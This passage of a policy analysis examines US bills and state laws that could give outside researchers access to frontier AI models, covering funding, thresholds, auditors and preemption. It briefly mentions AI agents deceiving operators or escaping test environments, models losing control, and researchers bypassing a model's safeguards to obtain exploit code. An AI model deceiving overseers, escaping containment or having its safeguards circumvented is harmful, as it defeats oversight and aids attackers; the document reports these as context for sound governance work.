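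Some parts would need changing. A platform can remove names from its data and hand over a copy, which a developer can't safely do with a model's weights. The law would have to specify the depth of access, where the work takes place and who pays for the computing time.

Timing would be harder for an AI version, because a developer may have replaced or deleted an unreleased model by the end of a six-month review, whereas old social media posts will usually still be there. It would need a fast review or a duty to preserve the model during the review.

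One current draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require large frontier developers to give model access to eligible maintainers of critical open-source software, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. These maintainers look after free code that banks, hospitals and governments depend on, and they would use the models for cybersecurity.

Replacing "eligible maintainers" with "approved researchers" would give a broker much of what it lacks, though developers would probably resist that version more strongly. Researchers want to find out what is wrong with the model. Maintainers want to use it to fix their own software, and ordinary queries would usually be enough for that.

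### Can a public computing resource supply the access?

The House Science Committee also voted 29–0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would put the National AI Research Resource into law. The resource has run as a pilot since 2024. MacKenzie explains in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that it gives researchers and students computing power, datasets and support. Obernolte, who also sponsors this bill, told the committee that without such a resource, advanced AI research might happen only inside large companies, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

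For open models, the resource already does much of what a broker would do, because it supplies the hardware, which is the expensive part. A university team can download the weights, run them on public machines and study them at any depth.

Computing power doesn't help much with closed models unless the developer cooperates. Companies contributed to the pilot; OpenAI, for example, pledged up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety and social effects. But credits pay for queries, and the company decides how many to donate. The bill's purpose is to share public resources, so a larger budget would buy more machines but wouldn't open any developer's weights.

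The resource would still make a good partner for a broker. It already takes applications from academics, and its reviewers divide scarce computing time among them. It could also run the researchers' side of a project, for example by training neural-network auditors like those of Goyal and colleagues on public machines while the closed model stayed on the developer's servers.

For fiscal 2026, Congress gave the pilot $30 million and let NIST spend up to $10 million on CAISI. An access programme might therefore be easier to fund as research infrastructure than as AI testing.

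### An AI institute with a statute

South Korea has put an AI safety institute into law. The government opened it in November 2024 inside a state-funded electronics research institute, a month before the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, including analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and cooperating with other countries.

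Article 12 permits the minister to run the institute but does not require the minister to keep it open. Other articles put obligations on the developers of very large models, but Article 12 gives the institute no power of its own to demand a model and does not task it with placing outside researchers. South Korea began with an administrative office and later gave it a legal basis, as H.R. 9363 would do for CAISI. In both cases the statute would mostly confirm what the office already did. Legislators who want such an office to broker access for outside researchers would have to write that role into the statute.

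### Authorized money and real money

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center, but that law alone would not let the center spend any of it. US federal spending usually requires two laws. The first, an authorization, creates or continues a programme and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. The second, an appropriation, lets the agency draw money from the Treasury, normally for one fiscal year (October to September). Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing.

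Congress can also appropriate money for something that has no authorization of its own. No statute establishes CAISI, for example, but the 2026 spending agreement lets NIST spend some of its money on the office.

| Figure for CAISI or its successor | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Agreement on fiscal 2026 spending | Appropriated |
| $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | H.R. 9363 | Proposed authorization |
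| $100 million a year | Obernolte's amendment to H.R. 9363 | Withdrawn |
| $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft |

Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" for the center's many duties. He withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, Roll Call reported. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. If all 15 special experts earned the maximum, their salaries would take about $4.4 million of the $20 million. The rest would have to cover other staff, secure rooms and computing before the center placed any outside researchers.

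The bill's funding and expiry dates don't quite match either. It authorizes money through fiscal 2032, but if enacted in January 2027, it would expire in January 2032, about a third of the way through that fiscal year.

Even the $10 million for 2026 is not guaranteed. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the agreement as providing "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, within "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's work on AI. NIST therefore has to spend at least $55 million on AI, but could give CAISI $2 million and still follow the agreement. An April letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) nevertheless describes $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI. The letter, signed by 26 organisations including Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley, asks Congress for more money for NIST and CAISI.

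NIST's 2027 budget is unsettled. The administration asked for $854 million, less than half of the $1,847 million that Congress provided for 2026. The House bill would give NIST's research programmes $725 million, excluding local projects, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Another stopgap would keep existing work going, but such laws normally forbid agencies to start new projects, so a broker founded this winter might have to wait for a full-year budget.

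Fees could make a center less dependent on yearly bargaining. The Great American draft would let CAISI charge large developers and the private verification bodies it licenses. The US patent office already charges fees, which Congress expects to cover its entire $4,956 million budget for 2026. But Congress still approves the office's spending each year, so fees wouldn't free a center from politics. For a broker, a compulsory fee would also be better than donated credits, because a developer couldn't stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

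### What a rider can do

An appropriations rider is a provision that Congress attaches to a spending law to control how agencies use their money. It can reserve money for a purpose, forbid spending it on something, set conditions on grants and contracts, or require a report. Because some spending law has to pass each year, a rider may pass where a separate bill would stall.

The simplest rider reserves money for a particular purpose. A draft of the 2027 spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) provides that "not less than $16,400,000" of one trade agency's money "shall be for" enforcing duties on unfairly priced Chinese imports. Congress could use the same wording to fund a research broker, for example by requiring NIST to spend at least $5 million on placing vetted researchers with developers that agree to host them. NIST would have to run the programme, but developers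 could decline to take part.

Such a sentence generally binds an agency only if Congress puts it in the statute itself. CAISI's $10 million appears in the explanatory statement, a document that accompanies the spending law and tells agencies how to divide their money. As passed, the 2026 act gives this statement the same effect as the usual joint statement from House and Senate negotiators. Agencies normally obey such statements even so, because the same committees decide their next budget. But in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service close a programme for disabled children that appeared in committee reports, because Congress had not reserved the money in the statute.

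NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which supports centers that advise small manufacturers, is a clear example of a protected programme. The 2026 agreement directs $175 million to it, sends at least 85 percent of that to the centers and forbids NIST to reduce their number. The administration requested nothing for the partnership in 2027, but the House bill keeps the $175 million. A broker with researchers in many congressional districts might win similar protection.

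Federal Budget IQ also reports that agencies face limits on moving money between programmes and on reorganising themselves, and must give 45 days' notice before layoffs. These rules would make it harder to close CAISI quietly, but it's less clear whether they would apply to moving a few officials to another office.

A budget rider can deter an agency from work that the rider does not forbid. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". It also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on gun research, to brain injuries. The rider did not ban research on guns, but the CDC largely stopped funding it for more than 20 years. Congress clarified in 2018 that such research was allowed, and the 2020 budget provided $25 million for it, shared between the CDC and the National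 Institutes of Health (NIH).

A similar sentence could severely limit a broker's work. If Congress forbade NIST to use its money "to regulate AI developers", cautious officials might stop asking for access to weights, even under voluntary agreements. The safest protection would be for the founding law to state explicitly that arranging research access does not count as regulation.

Conditions on funding are more useful to a broker. In the 2008 budget, Congress told the NIH to require the scientists it funds to submit their accepted papers to a public archive, for release within 12 months. This opened a large body of research without a general law on scientific publishing. The requirement applied only to scientists the agency funded, so a company that paid for its own research could keep the results private.

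Congress could try the same with AI by forbidding agencies to buy models from any developer that refuses access to researchers the broker has approved. Most of the leading American developers want government business, so this would give them some reason to comply. But a developer could give up the contracts, and would be most likely to do so when the access was most sensitive. A company might let researchers query a released model but give up a contract that put its unreleased weights at risk.

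The mildest rider orders a report, and its wording matters too. Akin Gump's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* gives a weak and a strong example. An explanatory statement "encourages" the Bureau of Labor Statistics to evaluate AI's effects on the economy, while the text of the law directs the head of Congress's audit office to deliver a technology assessment on wearable medical devices within 18 months. At little cost, Congress could order NIST to publish every year how many research requests each developer received and refused. NIST would need the developers' cooperation or the researchers' own records to compile the count, but publishing it would at least show how often developers refuse.

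A rider usually expires with the funds it is attached to. The 2026 act provides funds for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026, and courts and auditors presume that the conditions on those funds expire at the same time unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. To keep a rider in force, Congress has to renew it or write it as permanent law. Congress made the NIH archive requirement permanent in 2009 by applying it to that year "and thereafter". The gun rider lasted because Congress kept renewing it. A broker that depended on an annual rider could promise researchers access for only about a year at a time.

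A rider of this kind controls public money, so it cannot by itself bind a company that receives none. But Congress can attach a separate law to a spending package. In April 2024 it passed a foreign aid package that included the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. That law bound a private company because it set out a duty and penalties for private companies. Congress could pass a duty to admit researchers in the same way, but the law would still need all the provisions of an ordinary access statute.

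### The university team's request

H.R. 9363 would not give the university team access to the unreleased model. The team might qualify as a covered entity and sign an agreement with the new center, but the developer could still refuse, and the center would have no power to respond. An appropriation or a rider could pay the team's costs and put pressure on a developer that wanted federal contracts, but it couldn't compel one willing to lose them.

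A statute modelled on the platform bill could give the team access, provided it covered model weights and unreleased models. The science agency would approve the project, and the developer would then have to admit the team or face enforcement. The team could publish only what that law allowed, so the right to publish should be in the statute from the start. Under H.R. 9363 the director may publish the center's own evaluations, but the team would have no such right and would need the developer's consent to disclose what the developer had shared with the center.

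## Can a law oblige developers above a size or compute threshold to grant access?

Congress could pass such a law, and one pending bill comes close. The FRONTIER Act would make the richest AI developers give an outside assessor access to their records, staff and systems, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing. But the developer would choose the assessor, and independent researchers would get no access.

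Obernolte, who also sponsored the CAISI bill, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four colleagues on July 23, 2026. The act grew out of the larger Great American draft, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in committee.

### Which developers the bill covers

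The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) first applies a computation test. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), including those used in the original training run and in later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer".

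How much outside checking the developer faces then depends on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The bill includes affiliates in these figures, so a rich company can't avoid checks by putting its laboratory in a small subsidiary.

| Tier | Threshold | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
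| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | The yearly audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed private body |

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably all be in the top tier. But a company has to pass both financial tests to be placed there, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no outside check.

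### What the assessor would get to see

The licensed private body, called an independent verification organization (IVO), judges whether the developer's safety measures are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, unsupervised crime by the model, or loss of control.

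The developer must give the IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules, but they must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer limits the IVO's access in any important way, the IVO must describe the limit in its report.

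This is much stronger than Transluce's contract, under which OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Under the bill, a developer would break the law by refusing an IVO's request for something the IVO reasonably needed. The IVO's work also covers models the developer uses internally and has never released.

The access clause doesn't mention model weights, so it is unclear how deep the access would go. "Systems" surely includes some way to run the model, but an IVO that wanted to inspect activations or retrain the model would have to show that the assessment reasonably required it. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues would support its case, since their auditor couldn't detect doctored answers from the outputs alone. A developer could reply that the IVO's job is to assess safety practices, and that documents, interviews and ordinary tests are enough for that.

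The IVO must report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. A new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, could order extra assessments at any time to check earlier findings, to see whether the developer had fixed a problem, or to follow a significant change in risk, for example after a safety incident.

A developer that denied access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a year-long refusal could cost up to $365 million. A company that barely qualified for the top tier would spend an average of about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the maximum fine for the year would be about 11 percent of that. For a company with ten times the budget, it would be about 1 percent, which some might accept to prevent outsiders from examining an embarrassing model.

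The bill's other remedy, an injunction, would be a greater threat to such a company. The US attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply, and ignoring that order would be contempt of court. State attorneys general who opt in to the scheme could also sue. The IVO couldn't sue, so it would have to refer the violation to one of these attorneys general.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once the first suitable IVO received its licence, a developer would have up to a year to hire one. If the bill became law at the start of 2027 and the rules took the full 180 days, a developer could wait until at least mid-2028 before doing so.

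*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out another weakness: the only basis for the Under Secretary's office is a single line in the bill's definitions. The fees the bill collects from large developers would cover only the cost of registering those developers, so Congress would have to fund the licensing and supervision of IVOs separately.

### An auditor's access is not a researcher's access

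The bill obliges a developer to "retain" an IVO, which in practice means choosing and hiring one. The Under Secretary would license IVOs and check their independence from the AI industry, but the developer could still choose the licensed IVO it expected to be least troublesome.

An IVO's access is also limited to what it needs to judge catastrophic risk. A study of how deception develops during training might qualify, because a deceptive model is harder to control, but a study of whether the model gives poorer patients worse medical advice would not, however serious the harm.

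The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report rather than a research paper, and the bill doesn't give the people who did the work a right to publish anything separately.

The yearly audit that the middle tier also faces is even less useful for research. The auditor gets similarly broad access, but only to check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. The developer may require the auditor to work on site and may restrict note-taking and copying, which would make most experiments difficult.

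However, the definitions would help a broker, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as "deploying" it. A developer could therefore let a university team evaluate an unreleased model without first publishing the transparency report that deployment requires.

### Could researchers come in as subcontractors?

The bill lets outsiders whom the developer hasn't hired take part in an assessment only as subcontractors. An IVO may subcontract parts of the assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, and a university laboratory that studies the internals of models could well qualify.

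The subcontracted laboratory would "stand in the place" of the IVO and have to meet all the same obligations. That phrase suggests the laboratory would also inherit the IVO's right of access, but the rest of the clause mentions only obligations, and the access clause names only the IVO. A developer that disliked a particular laboratory could argue that it was required to admit only the IVO's own staff. Congress could settle this by adding "subcontractor" to the access clause.

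Even with that change, the laboratory would need an IVO that wanted to work with it. An organisation applying for a licence has to list its planned subcontractors and show their technical qualifications, so a team with a new idea might find it hard to join later. The conflict-of-interest rules would also apply and, depending on how the Under Secretary wrote them, might require a laboratory to give up free model credits from developers.

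The laboratory could work on only part of the assessment and would have to follow the confidentiality rules. The IVO remains responsible for the whole report and for certifying that it is accurate, so it would want a say over the laboratory's findings. For an academic, this work would be closer to consultancy than research.

A broker might do better by becoming an IVO itself. A nonprofit run by several universities could apply for a licence, collect proposals from researchers, and hire suitable researchers as subcontractors for its assessments. The July text appears to permit this, but a very large developer would have to choose the broker over other IVOs, and a company that fears academic scrutiny would have good reason to choose another.

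### Who should choose the assessor?

Trahan's revisions address this problem. According to Targeted News Service, she released a summary of the updated bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. The revised bill would guarantee evaluators access and let the government assign the evaluators.

There is good evidence that it matters who assigns auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much more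 truthful, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment achieved by itself. It suggests that Congress should change who pays assessors as well as who chooses them. Judging whether a model is safe is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, so an AI assessor has more room to be lenient without obviously lying.

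A broker with an IVO licence would be more realistic if the government assigned IVOs to developers, because the Under Secretary could then send the broker to a developer that would never have hired it. The broker could bring in university teams if the final text gives subcontractors the same access. The teams' questions would still have to serve the assessment, unless Congress also widened the assessment's purpose.

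Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the government to have more authority over private assessors. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked for standards that the government sets and enforces, with mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary promises cover only what the companies allow.

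Under the July bill, the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and assessments, but each developer would write its own framework and each IVO would propose its own methods. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, sees this as a strength. It argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, and that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier whose work is inadequate.

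Fathom is probably right that Congress shouldn't write a testing method into law, since the method would soon be out of date. But verifiers compete for developers' business as well as on quality, which gives them an incentive to please their clients. The threat of losing a licence does little to offset that incentive if the government discovers poor assessments only after something has gone wrong. Assigning verifiers to developers would remove most of the incentive while keeping the variety of methods.

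Developers have reasons to object. They would worry more about trade secrets reaching rivals, because an assessor the government assigns might work for those rivals the following year. The July bill also puts no limit on how many extra assessments the Under Secretary may order, and each would take up senior staff's time. An administration hostile to one company could use them to harass it.

Better drafting could address most of these objections. Congress could bar assessors from moving between competitors for a period, and require the Under Secretary to give written reasons for each extra assessment. The trade-secret objection would be stronger against a research broker, because it might place dozens of academics who have different employers and a professional interest in publishing.

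### How much does 10^26 cover?

Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open model of 2024 from a major American company, used less than two-fifths of the threshold. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

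An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

But many new models don't reach this threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations.

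This wouldn't necessarily exempt Anthropic from the bill. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and its revenue and spending then determine its tier. The gap is in the coverage of models below the threshold, because a developer's safety framework has to apply only to its "frontier models", and the IVO judges how the developer manages the risks of those. If an IVO asked to see a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, the developer might reply that the law didn't cover it.

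The bill would make this worse over time, because the Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model that needs 8 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 in two years, when the Under Secretary's first review of the threshold would be due. Developers also use better methods to build stronger models with the same computation, so some models would stay above the threshold, but many dangerous ones might fall below it.

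The bill requires the Under Secretary to set the threshold where it best captures models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the same section doesn't allow that.

Outsiders would also find it difficult to tell whether a model was above the threshold, because the bill doesn't list training computation among the facts a developer must include in its transparency reports or yearly registration.

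Developers could also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, because the bill's definition doesn't mention the computation that went into the larger model. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost exceeded $5 million.

### Would money or capability work better?

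A compute threshold has one advantage, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts, so a law can apply before the model exists. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations would go out of date in the same way, though later.

A revenue threshold is easy to verify and spares small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of a laboratory funded mainly by investment. Spending works better for such a laboratory. The bill's $1 billion threshold would pay for about seven training runs of the size estimated above, so a company that reaches it is clearly a serious developer. Spending also includes research and failed experiments, which the training figure for a finished model omits. The main drawback of using spending is that accountants can disagree about what counts as AI development, especially in a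 company with many other businesses.

A threshold based on capability most closely tracks the dangers people worry about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, modelled on those used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Federal agencies would define levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with stricter safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

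Someone has to test a model before anyone knows which level it belongs to. If the developer tests it, the developer effectively decides whether the law applies. An outside tester would need access before the threshold could trigger any right to it. Developers could also dispute the results, because models sometimes perform worse when testers don't know how to get the best out of them.

Spending is probably the best of these triggers for a research broker. Capability thresholds make sense for deciding which models need strict safeguards, but researchers often want to study a weaker model, such as an early version that shows when a behaviour first appeared. A law could apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI in three years and cover every model it had trained, regardless of how much compute each one used. The broker would keep the burden reasonable by approving only requests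 with a good scientific case.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only the Illinois law requires developers to bring in an outside party.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must report how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030,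 but legislators removed that requirement.

California's previous attempt, SB 1047, also included audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI had opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make the rules for frontier AI instead of leaving companies with a patchwork of state laws.

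New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office to oversee these developers. Like SB 53, it gives researchers no right to examine a model.

The yearly compliance audit in Illinois's SB 315 is the closest any state has come to compelling outside access, and it has the same limits as the audit in the FRONTIER Act.

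A state could go further and require developers to admit approved researchers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state. That influence would shrink considerably if Congress preempted state AI laws.

### How the bill would displace state access rules

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Both are called preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explained that the June draft's broad language could have preempted all three state frontier laws.

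The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but has the same targets. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and independent verification, or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of what the clause targets, so existing laws might not survive despite the word "new".

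A state law that required developers to give researchers access to study catastrophic risks would almost certainly fall under this clause. A law requiring access for research on discrimination or medical advice would have a better chance of falling outside it, because those subjects are not catastrophic risks. A developer could still argue that any outside examination of a model is a form of third-party auditing, whatever its subject.

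If the bill passed, states would keep their procurement rules. California could refuse to buy AI services from any developer that denied access to researchers approved by the state's universities. This would be the safest way for a state to secure access, though a developer could avoid the requirement by giving up the state's business.

Supporters of auditing disagree about whether the exchange is worthwhile. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its auditing provisions and narrower preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

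Whistleblower protections matter for access because a developer's employees would be the people most likely to know if it hid a model from its IVO or supplied a doctored version. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the June draft had strong whistleblower protections, all of which the July bill dropped. An employee could still report a safety incident through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill wouldn't protect that person's job. The same essay calls it a bold bet to displace named state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review. If a court struck down the access duty but left the preemption in place, developers would be required to give less access than they are now.

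A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, avoids this risk. Three other House members released an outline of it on the same day as Trahan's revisions. The act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes it as a floor that states may build on. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, says it would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work.

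Under such a law, Illinois could keep its audits and another state could add a right of access for researchers. The sponsors haven't yet published a bill and are still asking experts for advice, so people who want a research broker can still propose one. The most useful request would be a short clause giving approved researchers the same kind of access as the official assessors, with the right to pursue their own questions and publish the results.

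### The university team's request

The FRONTIER Act would not get the university team access to the unreleased model's weights. The team would have no right to request them, and the bill gives a broker no role. If an IVO subcontracted the team, the team might see the weights, but only if the model had used more than 10^26 operations and the assessment reasonably required access. The team still could not publish freely, because the confidentiality rules would bind it and its findings would go into the IVO's report.

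The November revisions could get a reluctant developer to accept an assessor it hadn't chosen, but the team would still need to join that assessor's staff or work under a subcontract. None of the three state laws would help the team. A law with a spending threshold could require developers to give the team access if it named researchers among the people they must admit.

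## Can access be made a condition of permission to release a model?

A legislature could make access a licence condition, banning the release of any frontier model until its developer has let approved outsiders examine it. The developer could refuse, but then it couldn't release the model. Similarly, under American medicines law, a company can withhold its trial results from the Food and Drug Administration, but it can't market the drug until it hands them over.

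A licence condition gives the government the most leverage just before a launch, when the developer has paid for the training and every week of delay helps its rivals. It gives little leverage over a model the developer never intends to release, such as one it uses only for its own research. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so withdrawing permission after that achieves little. With a closed model, the government could keep its leverage by permitting sales only as long as the developer continues to provide access.

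### The Risk Evaluation Act

The fullest American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced on September 29, 2025. It would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department is a plausible choice because it runs some of the world's fastest supercomputers and is used to guarding nuclear secrets.

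Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require a developer to supply, on request, whatever the program needs. Its examples include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its architecture and training. The word "provide" suggests that the department would receive its own copy of the weights. The FRONTIER Act would give assessors access to "systems" but doesn't mention weights.

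No one could deploy a model without meeting these duties. Deploying includes selling the model, giving outsiders access to it and publishing its weights. Violators would be liable for at least $1 million a day, and the bill sets no upper limit. The FRONTIER Act sets $1 million a day as the maximum penalty for denying access.

A developer that has taken part in the program and supplied the materials may release its model even if the tests went badly. The text doesn't require the department to approve anything, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as placing "pre-market approvals" inside an energy agency. The ban therefore makes release depend on access rather than on safety, which is close to what a research broker would want.

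In another way the bill is harsher than a pure licence condition, because it fines any covered developer that withholds materials, whether or not the developer releases the model. A developer is covered once it takes steps to start a training run. Keeping a model unreleased would be a defence only if the developer could show that the model wasn't meant for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

### Outside researchers under the bill

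The only provision on third parties directs the department to arrange "classified, independent third-party assessments" and blind evaluations "to the extent feasible". A university laboratory might gain access this way, but the department could decide that outside assessments weren't feasible, and the bill gives nobody a right to apply or appeal. Classified work would also exclude most foreign researchers and stop those who took part from publishing. The department would send its formal test reports to the developers and its recommendations for regulation to Congress.

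The range of subjects is better for researchers than in the FRONTIER Act, which is limited to catastrophic risk. The Energy Department would test for "adverse AI incidents", which include deception by the model and loss of control, as well as serious damage to civil liberties, competition or job markets. An economist's study of a model's effect on employment could plausibly fall within that scope.

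Congress could turn this into a researcher-access law with a short amendment. To release a model, a developer must take part in the program and supply materials. If Congress also required developers to admit researchers approved by a broker, the same ban and fines would enforce that duty. The amendment would also have to let those researchers do unclassified work and specify where they do it. Collecting several companies' model weights in one department would create a major target for spies, so supervised work at the developer's offices might be safer.

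Developers would also object to the program's duty to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seemed likely. They would be handing their most valuable property to an office that was also working out whether the state should take them over. Developers would cooperate more readily with a broker if someone else did that planning.

Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers testing before release important but "not enough" and wants developers to report problems afterwards. Researchers also need information after release, since some questions arise only once millions of people have used a model. The bill would partly meet this need because the department could keep requesting materials after release, until the program expires after seven years.

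The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee and, like H.R. 9363, it will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it.

### Would Cantwell's testing be mandatory?

In October 2026, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released a framework for AI legislation that would make testing mandatory. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that NIST would set safety standards and models subject to them would need "continuous" testing by the government and third-party groups. Independent audits would check that developers complied. This goes well beyond the voluntary testing in the bill Cantwell sponsored with Todd Young in February.

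But the framework contains no legislative text. A committee aide told Roll Call that enforcement had not been settled and could include civil or criminal penalties. Mandatory testing is also different from a licence, and nothing in the reported framework would stop a developer from releasing a model during a dispute with the testers.

The aide suggested that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a biological weapon, while third parties might test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Some university groups already study this kind of deception. However, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* records Cantwell's view that federal agencies and the National Laboratories must take the lead, so academics might get only the work the agencies don't want.

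### How Commerce took two models off the market

In June 2026 the government kept two models off the market without any licensing law. Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone.

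The letter followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small, because in the company's own tests several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

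On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos again. It withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

### Is access to a model an export?

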